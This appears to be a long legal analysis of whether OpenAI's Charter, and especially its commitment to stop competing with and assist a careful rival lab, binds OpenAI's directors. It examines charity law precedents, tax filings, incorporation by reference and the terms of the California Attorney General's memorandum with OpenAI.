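Suppose OpenAI's directors accept that a rival lab is careful and shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI's researchers put the rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, but OpenAI keeps competing. Whether the directors have breached their duties depends mainly on how they reached that result.

The directors are in the worst position if the board never discusses the commitment, because the business judgment rule protects decisions and they haven't made one. If the forecast never reached them, the claim is that they were grossly negligent in failing to ask. If it did reach them and they kept the subject off the agenda, a court could infer that they consciously disregarded the mission. Even then, a judge would be more likely to order the directors to consider the question than to help the rival. A court could have ordered Fred Kirby to appoint members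 because his certificate required it, but no governing document requires OpenAI to assist anyone.

In another version, the board discusses the commitment, takes advice and decides not to keep it. Its minutes record three reasons: the rival might refuse help, giving one lab an unchallenged lead would concentrate power, and OpenAI can do more for safety as a leading lab. A court would probably accept these reasons, though an outsider may find them self-serving, provided that the directors were informed and free of conflicts. Each reason concerns the mission, and reasonable people could believe it.

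The result could change if the minutes mentioned only the share price. The Foundation's directors owe their duty to a charitable purpose, which does not include investors' returns. The PBC's directors may normally weigh stockholders' interests, but according to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. It isn't clear that continuing to compete is such a decision, but OpenAI justified the clause on safety grounds, which is a strong argument that it is.

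The wide protection for this second board troubles both people who distrust the directors and people who distrust the investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They found only one earlier use of such guardians, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where in their account the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The deference that protects OpenAI's board if it keeps racing would also protect the Foundation's directors if they made an honest and informed decision to stop.

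In the last version, the board openly repeals the clause and then continues. On the reasoning in *UniSuper*, the board can do this by itself unless a contract or another binding commitment prevents it. Repeal also removes most of the claim that, after that point, OpenAI misled the public about its intentions. The California MOU complicates this because it requires OpenAI PBC to publish the Charter, and rewriting the text would at least raise the question of which version the company must publish.

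A valid repeal doesn't end a court's inquiry. *Oberly* describes an earlier Delaware case about a hospital whose trustees amended the bylaws to make themselves members. They had the formal power to do so, but the court found the amendment unreasonable because it upset the existing members' settled expectation of voting on who could join. The comparison is loose because humanity has no vote at OpenAI, but the case suggests that judges may look at how and why a board used a power. Timing would be the most obvious evidence. A repeal years before any rival was close would look like a change of strategy, while one in the week after the 60% forecast would look like an attempt to escape the commitment. News Corporation's board similarly retreated from its policy on the day a hostile bidder appeared. The purpose clause would also remain in force, and the repeal wouldn't change whether racing this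 rival threatened the mission.

### A fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI's statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" seems to offer a way around these difficulties. If the directors owe a duty directly to humanity, perhaps they wrong humanity by breaking a promise made to protect it, regardless of how corporate law treats board policies.

OpenAI's claim that it owes a fiduciary duty to humanity has some merit, because people often become fiduciaries by agreeing to act for someone else, and OpenAI has publicly agreed to act for everyone. But a fiduciary normally looks after an identifiable person or fund. Latsonas compares OpenAI's claim with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who leased and developed a property together. Near the end of the lease, Salmon accepted a new and more valuable one from the landlord without telling Meinhard. The court held that he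 should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it. The judges could work out exactly what Salmon owed because the case involved one partner and one lease. Humanity includes people who would gain from AGI arriving quickly and people who would lose, and Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty that broad could constrain anyone.

Charities often have very broad purposes. The Kirby foundation's were "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational", and the court still held its directors to a special duty. A broad purpose rules out some acts, such as giving the assets to a director's family, but it rarely settles a choice between two plausible ways of doing good. OpenAI would face that kind of choice if a careful rival took the lead.

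Even a clear breach would not let a member of the public sue. Delaware leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose to the attorney general, and OpenAI can't give the public standing by declaring a duty on its website. A federal court held that even Elon Musk, a founder and donor, lacked standing to bring claims on the charity's behalf, and dismissed them. The closest official counterpart to OpenAI's sentence is the statement of the board's duties in the memorandum with the California Attorney General. It makes those duties apply "in accordance with Delaware law", which leaves Delaware's rules about who may sue unchanged.

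In May 2025 Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to have a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter written into OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would override the ordinary duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The request suggests that OpenAI's critics understood that the declaration on OpenAI's website did not already have this effect. The declaration could still help an attorney general who brought a case. If the Foundation's directors defended a decision to keep racing by citing duties to investors, the attorney general could respond with OpenAI's own ranking of its duties.

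## How outside texts serve as evidence of a charity's purpose

An attorney general who quoted the Charter against OpenAI's directors would be using it as evidence of what the purpose clause means. A judge would have to decide whether to consider that evidence before weighing it.

### When a judge looks past the purpose clause

Judges in Delaware and California read a certificate of incorporation, including a nonprofit's purpose clause, much as they read a contract. They start with the wording, but the two states differ on when a judge may consider outside evidence, as Not For Private Gain explained in its April 2025 letter to their attorneys general. A Delaware judge applies the plain meaning of the words and turns to outside evidence only if they are ambiguous. A California judge may consider it whenever it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear.

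This difference could decide a case about OpenAI. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate to make its purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A Delaware judge could find those words broad but unambiguous, disregard the Charter and leave the choice of means to the directors.

The Charter is easiest to introduce as evidence of what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means, because the term has no settled meaning. OpenAI published a definition in the Charter, and its lawyers cited that definition in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's Attorney General. OpenAI would therefore find it awkward to argue that the Charter is irrelevant to its purpose. But a judge could use the Charter to define AGI and still refuse to use it to decide what "ensure" requires.

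It is also unsettled which state's rule would apply. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, which points to Delaware law, but its lawyers declined to argue the question in their letter, written while they were cooperating with both attorneys general. Even in California, an outside text has legal effect only through the governing documents. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI describes the office's job as including "ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation" (the articles are what California calls the certificate). That description doesn't mention published policies.

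### What the courts relied on

Once judges look beyond the certificate, they may consider what the founders said, how the charity has operated, and what it told donors and the tax authorities. The best-known examples concern a medical college and two hospitals.

In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that three of a college's 26 trustees were entitled to sue the other 23. The majority trustees planned to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The college's articles stated the purpose of running "an osteopathic medical and surgical college", but they also mentioned teaching all branches of learning related to health. The majority trustees argued that this second phrase was broad enough to cover the change.

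The complaint relied on three kinds of outside evidence. The college had taught osteopathy continuously from 1914 to 1961, it had presented itself to the public and the profession as an osteopathic college, and it had raised donations, scholarship funds and research grants on that basis. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court assumed these facts were true and did not decide how much each kind of evidence was worth. On those facts, it held that the college's main purpose was to train osteopaths, and that it could teach conventional medicine only as far as this helped train them. The Attorney General had stayed out of the dispute on the ground that the change would not harm the public interest. The court rejected that reason because a charity has to serve its own purpose, even if it could benefit the public in some other way.

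In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California Court of Appeal case, a hospital wanted to lease its building to a private operator for 25 years and spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of Los Angeles. It noted that its articles also mentioned medical treatment in general and "acts of Christian charity". Both sides agreed that a charity's conduct helps show its purpose, and the hospital called such evidence "virtually controlling".

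The court began with the articles and found them enough on their own to show that the corporation's main purpose was to run a hospital. The corporation's name described a hospital, each of its purposes assumed that one existed, and none mentioned clinics. The court then listed outside evidence that made this conclusion "inescapable". The corporation had operated a hospital continuously since 1927. It had run a clinic since 1932, but inside the hospital and with the hospital's resources. It had told California's Franchise Tax Board that it was in the "business of running a hospital", had made similar statements to federal and county tax authorities, and had asked the public for money for hospital purposes. The court said these acts "further bind" the corporation to its main purpose. The corporation could still operate clinics, but not in place of the hospital.

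For someone who wants to use the Charter, "further bind" is the most helpful phrase in these cases, because it implies that public statements are more than background. The word "further" is equally important, because the articles had already settled the question, and the court never said that a public statement could create a restriction that the articles lacked.

A New York trial judge, Bernard Fried, used a board vote as evidence in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999). The hospital's board had agreed to sell its buildings for $41 million and planned to open diagnostic and treatment centers in underserved parts of the city. The hospital's certificate described a hospital for acute illnesses, plastic surgery and diseases of the eye, ear, nose and throat, with a teaching school. The hospital's lawyers argued that the centers fitted this purpose because New York's health statute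 counts them as hospitals, an argument the judge called sophistry. In April 1999 the board had authorized an amendment to the certificate to cover the centers, although it never submitted one. The judge treated the vote as "behavioral evidence" that the directors knew they were changing the hospital's mission.

The board also said it was returning to an "original mission" of serving the poor. This claim first appeared in the minutes two months after the board had voted to sell. The only written support for it was a report by the hospital's financial adviser, who would earn a fee from a sale. The judge concluded that the board had adopted the new mission because it had decided to sell. He refused to approve the sale, writing that a charity's directors have a "duty of obedience" to its purposes and should abandon its central mission only as a last resort.

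*Manhattan Eye* is a weaker precedent for a suit against OpenAI's directors than it appears. New York law required the hospital to persuade the court that the sale would promote its purposes, whereas someone suing OpenAI's directors would normally have to prove the case against them. All three disputes also concerned charities whose governing documents named a concrete activity, such as running a hospital. OpenAI's purpose is an outcome, so a court would have to rely much more on outside texts to interpret it.

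### Which of OpenAI's texts should count most

OpenAI has described its purpose in several ways. The texts below include the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's registry of charities and the operating agreement of its former for-profit subsidiary.

| Date | Text | How it describes the purpose or goal |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2015 | Original certificate | Fund AI research, development and distribution; seek to open source the technology "when applicable" |
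| December 11, 2015 | Founding announcement | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from any need for financial return |
| August 2017 | California registration | Do research toward the same goal; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| April 2018 | The Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, by building it or by helping others to |
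| From 2019 | Subsidiary's operating agreement | Ensure that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity |
| April 2020 | Amended certificate | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Statements made close to a certificate's adoption are usually better evidence of its meaning than later ones. The 2015 founding announcement, which OpenAI published three days after filing its original certificate, therefore seems to be better evidence than the Charter, which came more than two years later. A director could argue that the Charter shows only how OpenAI's thinking had developed by 2018.

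In 2020, OpenAI replaced its old purpose clause with one that closely follows the Charter's sentence about its mission. The Charter therefore predates the 2020 clause and is probably the best evidence of where its wording came from. The founding announcement helps to explain the earlier clause.

Directors can reasonably reply that the board had the whole Charter available when it amended the certificate, and adopted the mission without the stop-and-assist clause. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the Kirby father's letter. This reply defeats any claim that the board wrote the whole Charter into the certificate. It is less effective against the narrower claim that OpenAI meant the same thing by the same words in 2018 and 2020.

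The weight of a statement also depends on who made it. In *Manhattan Eye* the judge gave more weight to the board's recorded vote than to its president's later account of the plan. By the same reasoning, a resolution of OpenAI's board or a signed filing should count for more than an executive's remark in an interview. Not For Private Gain quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's goal isn't to be the one to build AGI, and Altman as saying in 2018 that OpenAI had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". Neither man could define the corporation's purpose by himself. Altman's written testimony to Congress in 2023 is stronger evidence, because he gave it as chief executive and was describing OpenAI's legal structure to lawmakers.

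Private messages from before the founding can show the founders' motives, but they don't all support OpenAI's critics. In an email from May 2015, also quoted by Not For Private Gain, Altman wrote that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The email supports the view that the founders distrusted development for profit, but it also suggests that they wanted to develop AI before Google did.

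The most important conflict among the texts is over whether OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI turns out well or to build it. Stepping aside for a rival could fulfill the first purpose but would mean giving up the second. OpenAI's lawyers used both versions in their 2025 letter, where they quoted the mission with the verb "ensure" but also described it as building or developing AGI. The certificate uses "ensure", and its wording should prevail because it ranks above the other texts.

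The texts also conflict on openness, but this conflict is easier to resolve. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but wrote in the Charter that it expected to publish less. The original certificate only required it to seek to open source technology "when applicable", so a judge could treat publishing less as a change in method rather than purpose.

### What tax filings can prove

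Federal tax law has its own rule about outside statements. To qualify for exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, an organization must pass one test of its founding documents and another of its activities. The Internal Revenue Service's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a regulation better known as 26 CFR 1.501(c)(3)-1, sets out the details.

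Paragraph (b) of the regulation requires the articles to limit the organization to exempt purposes, such as charity, science or education. If their wording is broader than that, neither a record of purely charitable work nor "statements or other evidence" that the members intend to pursue only exempt purposes can repair the defect. A lab whose certificate lets it carry on any lawful business for any purpose can't qualify for exemption by publishing a charter that promises to serve humanity. It would have to amend the certificate. The regulation defines "articles" as the written instrument that creates the organization, and gives a "corporate charter", in the legal sense, as an example. OpenAI's Charter doesn't meet that definition because it was published more than two years after OpenAI was created.

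The Fourth Circuit's *Taxation with Representation, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1978) is less strict. The federal appeals court said that a judge applying the test of founding documents may look beyond the certificate "in an appropriate case". This is hard to reconcile completely with the regulation, but OpenAI doesn't need the exception because its original certificate already limited it to charitable and educational purposes.

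The regulation doesn't stop a state judge from using the Charter as evidence. It sets the requirements for a tax exemption and leaves the meaning of the articles to the law of the state where the organization was created. For OpenAI, that is Delaware law, including its rule about ambiguity.

OpenAI applied for its tax exemption on September 1, 2016, and received it two months later. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations or for "developing commercial products or equipment". It has since done both. The regulation requires applicants to describe their proposed activities, so these statements were forecasts. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI would have to report such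 changes on its annual returns, and that it had done so. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its mission had stayed the same while its methods had evolved.

OpenAI went further in one passage of the application, where it described regularly sharing its research with the public as "central to the mission". This statement about purpose would weaken any claim by directors that openness had never been part of OpenAI's purpose. It has limited value today because it explained the purpose clause of 2015, which has since been replaced.

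OpenAI's 2017 registration is good evidence of the nonprofit's purpose, because OpenAI's president signed it under penalty of perjury, but it is not the purpose clause. The form asked for the nonprofit's "primary activity", and OpenAI attached the certificate containing its actual purpose. Critics sometimes confuse the two. The consumer group Public Citizen (2024), in a letter urging California's Attorney General to investigate whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution, took the research goal in the registration to be the nonprofit's "express purpose".

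The annual returns have attracted more attention because their wording keeps changing. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) described the goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit and helping the world build "safe AI technology". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's return for 2024 described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and omitted the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

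Dropping "safely" from its tax return did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. A tax return can't amend a certificate, and the form requires only a brief description of the "mission or most significant activities". The new wording also matches the sentence in OpenAI's 2020 certificate, which didn't include "safely" either. The missing phrase about financial return was arguably more important, because it limited what could drive OpenAI's decisions, but the 2020 certificate, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, still ruled out operating for anyone's "private gain".

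The older returns are more useful to a critic than the deletion. They show that OpenAI repeatedly told the federal government that it aimed for safe AI. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025, the subsidiary's operating agreement also used the word "safe", and OpenAI's lawyers wrote that month of "developing safe AGI". Directors who argued that OpenAI's purpose did not include safety would have to explain these statements. The deletion would matter more if internal records showed that someone had removed the word to give OpenAI more freedom. Like the vote in *Manhattan Eye*, it would then be a sign of what the directors thought they were doing.

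### Reading the mission with and without the Charter

The Charter's value as evidence depends on how much it changes the meaning of "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The table shows how those words apply to five possible decisions, first when read alone and then with the Charter as a guide.

| Decision | Purpose clause alone | Purpose clause read with the Charter |
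|---|---|---|
| Abandon all work on AGI and spend the money on hospitals and schools | Probably ruled out, because it serves a different purpose | Ruled out |
| Help a small group to control AGI for its own benefit | Ruled out by "all of humanity" | Ruled out, with more emphasis on concentrated power |
| Stop developing AI and work only on policy and safety advocacy | Allowed | Hard to justify, because OpenAI called such advocacy insufficient |
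| Refuse to help a careful rival because OpenAI must be the one to build AGI | Open to argument | Ruled out, because OpenAI counts helping others succeed as fulfilling the mission |
| Keep competing with a careful rival because the directors honestly believe this is safer for humanity | Allowed | Probably allowed, but the directors would need a convincing explanation |

The Charter makes the most difference in the fourth row, where directors could no longer justify competing by saying that stepping aside is incompatible with OpenAI's purpose. It doesn't rule out other reasons for competing. It can also count against directors who are too cautious (third row), because OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective.

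Not For Private Gain argues that the certificate's plain words already make building AGI only a means to the mission, and cites the Charter as confirmation. It reads the stop-and-assist clause as OpenAI's own description of a case where racing would undermine the mission. It applies the same reasoning to competition with China, arguing that if humanity needs an American lab to reach AGI first, OpenAI might serve its purpose best by giving its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government.

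OpenAI's lawyers gave the best opposing reading in their answer to a petition from a different coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. They also relied on the Charter, but cited its sentence about the cutting edge. On their reading, competing is normally how OpenAI protects humanity, because it can shape AGI's effects only if it keeps up with the leaders, which is expensive. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, companies with no charitable mission would control the technology, and a few powerful people might end up with most of its benefits.

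The letter from OpenAI's lawyers does not mention the stop-and-assist clause. Their reading explains why OpenAI competes in general, but the clause covers the exceptional case in which the leading project is itself careful and value-aligned. Not For Private Gain is therefore more convincing on what the purpose is, while OpenAI's lawyers plausibly explain how directors might pursue it most of the time.

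The two readings could still lead to the same decision if no rival ever qualified. OpenAI's lawyers stressed that its competitors are for-profit companies without a charitable commitment, and that Elon Musk's xAI has no charitable mission even though it was a public benefit corporation. If "value-aligned" means having a charity's legal duty to humanity, hardly any leading lab could meet the condition, and OpenAI would have promised almost nothing. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI considered other frontier AI companies not to be "mission aligned", and why.

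## How a pledge becomes binding when another instrument adopts it

OpenAI's Charter has no legal force of its own, but it can become binding if a contract or certificate of incorporation adopts it as a term. Breaking the Charter then also breaks that document. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. For example, a building contract can require the work to meet a published fire code, which then binds the builder even though the contract doesn't repeat the code's rules.

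Two sets of binding documents have mentioned the Charter. The agreements that governed OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary from 2019 put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, but they stopped governing the business in October 2025. The California MOU is still in force, and its wording on the Charter is weaker.

### What adoption requires

A binding document adopts another text only if it identifies the text clearly and contains words that turn the text into an obligation. The Delaware Supreme Court requires an explicit manifestation of intent to incorporate another document, a rule it stated in *Realty Growth Investors v. Council of Unit Owners* (1982). California courts look for a clear and unequivocal reference, and both sides must know the other text or be able to find it easily. The Charter is a public web page, so it would pass that last test.

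The adopted text may also change later. In *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997), a strawberry breeder had signed an agreement about his inventions that referred him to the university's patent policy, which then promised inventors half of net royalties. The university later reduced the share and wanted to pay him at the lower rate. The California Court of Appeal held that the agreement had incorporated the policy as it stood when he signed, so the university could not cut his share by revising the policy.

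Drafters can avoid such disputes by giving the date of the text they adopt, but the company is then bound to that wording even if it no longer suits the technology. They can also adopt the text "as amended from time to time", though this lets the company change its own obligation by amending the pledge.

Under section 102(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, most provisions of a certificate of incorporation can also depend on facts outside the certificate, including a decision by a particular person or body, if the certificate clearly states how those facts affect the provision. OpenAI could therefore write the stop-and-assist clause into a certificate and name a committee to decide when a rival is close to AGI, a decision the Charter assigns to nobody.

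The California MOU successfully adopts another document, though not the Charter. Under paragraph 9, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee "will have the authorities granted in" a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024. The date identifies the document being adopted, and the words "will have" give it effect. The written consent isn't public, but a contract can adopt a private document if both parties have access to it.

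### The for-profit subsidiary, 2019 to 2025

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, the partnership that became its for-profit arm, and wrote that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation is to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". The paperwork for investors and employees began with a notice of this obligation in a large purple box. A limited liability company later replaced the partnership. Its operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quoted in May 2025, gave the company a duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter", and provided that this duty would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Aestas, LLC (2023), a Delaware company connected with the for-profit arm, put the same notice on the first page of its agreement. The notice also stated that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation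 to do so.

The undated reference to "the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" is clearly to the 2018 principles, since OpenAI's announcement of the same arrangement plainly referred to them. Without that announcement, a lawyer might wonder whether the phrase meant the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

The sentence gave the company a "duty" to the Charter's principles that outranked profit. But it mainly settles what happens when the principles and profit conflict, and it doesn't require the company to carry out each of the Charter's commitments. Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies wide freedom to expand, restrict or remove fiduciary duties in their agreements, so OpenAI could have created a duty to stop competing with a careful rival, but it wrote a more general duty to the principles.

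In practice, the clause would have protected OpenAI's managers more than it compelled them. If they had given up a profitable product to help a rival, any investor who sued would already have signed an agreement that put the Charter first. OpenAI's announcement even said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a competitive race, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". The Charter doesn't mention a merger, so this was OpenAI's own account of how far its assistance might go. If managers had ignored the Charter to make more money, few investors would have wanted to sue. Enforcement would have been left to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary, and to the attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit.

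The same imbalance affects later edits to the Charter. Under the reasoning in *Shaw*, an investor could have objected if OpenAI had rewritten the Charter to the investor's disadvantage. But a weaker Charter would usually have made investors better off, so those who signed the agreement had little reason to defend the original wording.

OpenAI apparently put the mission first in the partnership agreement partly for tax reasons, but chose to add the reference to the Charter. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI said that it had protected the nonprofit's tax exemption in part by requiring the agreement to give the nonprofit's exempt purposes priority over maximizing profits for the other participants. That explanation does not mention the Charter.

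The clause lasted only as long as the operating agreement that contained it. When the company became OpenAI PBC in October 2025, a certificate of incorporation replaced that agreement as its main governing document, and OpenAI left out the reference to the Charter.

### The certificate and guidelines of OpenAI PBC

OpenAI PBC filed its certificate on October 28, 2025, and Obsolete's news report *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* included a copy the same day. Article III makes the nonprofit's mission the PBC's public benefit and requires the directors to consider only that mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says that the stop-and-assist commitment would need to be in this certificate to bind the PBC legally, and that it is not there. In May the campaign had asked for the certificate to include a more general provision,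 a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter.

Article III contains no words that adopt the Charter. Someone could still argue that the mission in Article III includes the Charter's account of how to pursue it, but they would be using the Charter as evidence of purpose, with the difficulties that involves.

The PBC's corporate governance guidelines could also include a duty to follow the Charter. A board can normally change an internal policy like this by itself, but paragraph 7 of the California MOU requires the Foundation's written approval for any amendment to the guidelines, so the PBC could not remove the duty alone. The MOU requires only that the guidelines be "robust", so OpenAI has no obligation to the state to put the Charter in them.

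### Three readings of paragraph 4

The Charter's only remaining link to a binding document is therefore paragraph 4 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General. It provides that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, as found at its web address, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This sentence could create a duty to publish the Charter, create a duty to follow it, or state a fact that the Attorney General relied on in deciding not to oppose the restructuring.

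The easiest grammatical reading is that the PBC has a duty to publish, and the rest of the sentence describes the document. OpenAI would comply by leaving the Charter on its website, even if its directors did not intend to step aside for anyone. This duty would still have some use. OpenAI's restructuring plan of December 2024 had not mentioned the Charter, so there was a real chance that it would disappear. Having to display the Charter also makes it harder for OpenAI to deny that it made the promise.

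The memorandum's words "will use" could impose a duty on OpenAI to follow its published principles. The memorandum introduces its terms with "It is therefore agreed", and it uses "will" for plain obligations, such as the Foundation's duty to give 21 days' notice of certain changes. It would also be odd for the state to make OpenAI publish principles that OpenAI was free to ignore.

But the drafters used more direct language when they wanted to control conduct. The Foundation's board "shall cause" the nonprofit to carry out its purpose, the PBC will be "contractually obligated" to give the nonprofit staff and resources, and paragraph 9 adopts the board's written consent by name and date. Paragraph 4 has no comparable wording. Using a set of principles also demands less than performing every commitment in them. The stop-and-assist clause comes under the Charter's heading of long-term safety,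 along with a promise to do safety research, so the PBC could say that it applies that principle through its research and its safety committee. A judge who accepted this second reading would still have to decide what the clause requires of a company whose rival may or may not be "close". Judges are reluctant to order anyone to perform such an uncertain promise.

In contract law, a representation is a statement that one side makes to persuade the other to agree. The memorandum puts its main terms under the heading "Representations", and in paragraph 22 the Attorney General agrees not to object "in reliance on" them. On this reading, OpenAI told California that the Charter describes how the PBC will pursue its mission, and California let the restructuring go ahead partly for that reason. The memorandum also covers other documents and information that OpenAI supplied during the state's review,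 probably including its May 2025 letter, which relied on the Charter to explain why OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge.

A statement about future conduct is normally a misrepresentation only if the speaker did not mean it at the time. The Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI had already given up on the Charter's principles by October 2025. The new principles Altman published six months later, without the stop-and-assist clause, are weak evidence of that, since OpenAI could have changed its mind in between. Internal messages from autumn 2025 would be much better evidence. Even with proof of misrepresentation, California could hardly undo the restructuring after so many investors had bought shares, and would more likely use the misrepresentation to obtain stronger terms.

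The first and third readings fit together well and fit the text better than the second does. OpenAI has a duty to publish the Charter, and it has told the state that the Charter describes how the PBC will act. One can argue that OpenAI also has a duty to follow the Charter, but the case for that is considerably weaker.

Summaries of the agreement have made it sound firmer than it is. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview page from November 2025, includes a summary saying that the Charter and its "stop and assist" commitment remain "binding". Tyler Whitmer, the litigator interviewed, was more careful. He said he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the PBC's certificate, but it was not there. He thought the reference to the Charter was a good sign of what the company would consider itself bound to, and that it would at least guide the attorneys general in their oversight.

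Whitmer is also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, which wrote in its November statement that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter. That word does not appear in paragraph 4. Not For Private Gain (2026) used "adopt" again in the main text of its September report, but the report's table of commitments is closer to the agreement. The table describes the obligation as publishing the Charter, and rates OpenAI compliant because the page is still online.

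The campaign's best evidence for a stronger meaning comes from an attorney in the Delaware Attorney General's office, who told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The remark shows that the office cared about the Charter, but the concession could have been that OpenAI would acknowledge the document and keep it public. The remark is also weak evidence of what California's negotiators meant, because the attorney worked for Delaware.

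Paragraph 4 does not settle which version of the Charter the PBC must publish. It refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, without a date or an attached copy. Paragraph 3 refers to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified" in its certificate, so the drafters knew how to specify a fixed version, and OpenAI could argue that they deliberately left the Charter open to change. The Attorney General could reply, citing *Shaw*, that no party may rewrite its own side of an agreement, and that he relied on the Charter he had read. His reply seems stronger against a change that removed the stop-and-assist clause than against one that updated an outdated sentence.

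### Firmer terms in the same memorandum

Some of the memorandum's other terms control what OpenAI does rather than what it displays. Each of those terms in the table also has a legal source besides the memorandum.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Second legal source | Example of a clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The PBC publishes the Charter | None | The PBC takes the Charter off its website |
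| 8 | PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The PBC's certificate | Directors weigh the share price when deciding whether a model is safe to release |
| 9 | The safety committee has an effective right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions | A contract between the PBC and the Foundation | The PBC takes such an action against the committee's decision |
| 11 | The safety committee can require precautions and halt releases, even of models within the normal risk limits | The Foundation's control of the committee and its contract with the PBC | The PBC releases a model that the committee has halted |

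These terms could produce part of what the stop-and-assist clause promises. If a race with a careful rival became dangerous, the safety committee could halt OpenAI's releases, and the PBC's directors could not object that stockholders would lose money. But a halt on releases wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from training more advanced models, and no paragraph gives the committee power to make OpenAI help a competitor, which only the Charter promises.

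The memorandum also gives the Charter little protection against quiet changes. Paragraph 7 lists six actions for which the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval, including amending the governance guidelines, changing the stated mission, selling material assets and issuing certain shares. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of the Foundation's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Neither list mentions the Charter, so OpenAI can rewrite it without first notifying the Attorney General.

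A notice under paragraph 19 must include all the material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a transaction on the list. Because of the omission, a change to the Charter neither requires such a notice nor allows him to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He might hear about a change at his office's regular meetings with OpenAI, which take place quarterly with senior PBC staff and twice a year with members of the Foundation's board. OpenAI has to provide "timely information" on its progress toward the mission, but it is debatable whether the deletion of one promise counts as information about progress.

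### How California could enforce the memorandum

Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accept its jurisdiction. The memorandum doesn't specify which state's law governs its interpretation, although it refers to Delaware law for the directors' fiduciary duties. A judge in San Francisco would probably read the rest under California law, which is more open to outside evidence of what words mean. That would help an attorney general who wants to show what "will use" meant to the negotiators.

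Paragraph 25 limits the use of such evidence by providing that the memorandum contains all the agreed terms and that no other understandings, "oral or otherwise", bind the parties. If someone from OpenAI had told the state by telephone that the PBC would obey the stop-and-assist clause, California could not enforce that assurance as a separate promise. It could still offer the call as evidence of what the words in paragraph 4 mean, provided they can reasonably have that meaning.

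OpenAI cannot leave the agreement by itself, because paragraph 27 allows termination only with the written consent of both parties. This makes the memorandum much more durable than a board policy, and it is the main reason the reference to the Charter matters. Even if a future board repealed every internal policy, OpenAI would still owe California whatever paragraph 4 requires.

In paragraph 28, the Attorney General says he is relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, which OpenAI has asserted are accurate "in all material respects". He also reserves all his rights, so he can bring a charity regulator's ordinary claims, such as breach of fiduciary duty, without first proving that OpenAI broke the memorandum. Under paragraph 22, his promise not to object holds only if there were no material omissions and no "material change" that would require OpenAI to update what it had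 told him. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the second condition ended when the restructuring closed. OpenAI would surely argue that it did, since otherwise the promise could lapse whenever the business changed.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breach, so the Attorney General would have to ask the court for a suitable remedy. The court could enforce a duty to publish by ordering the page restored, but it is difficult to imagine a remedy for breach of a duty to "use" principles.

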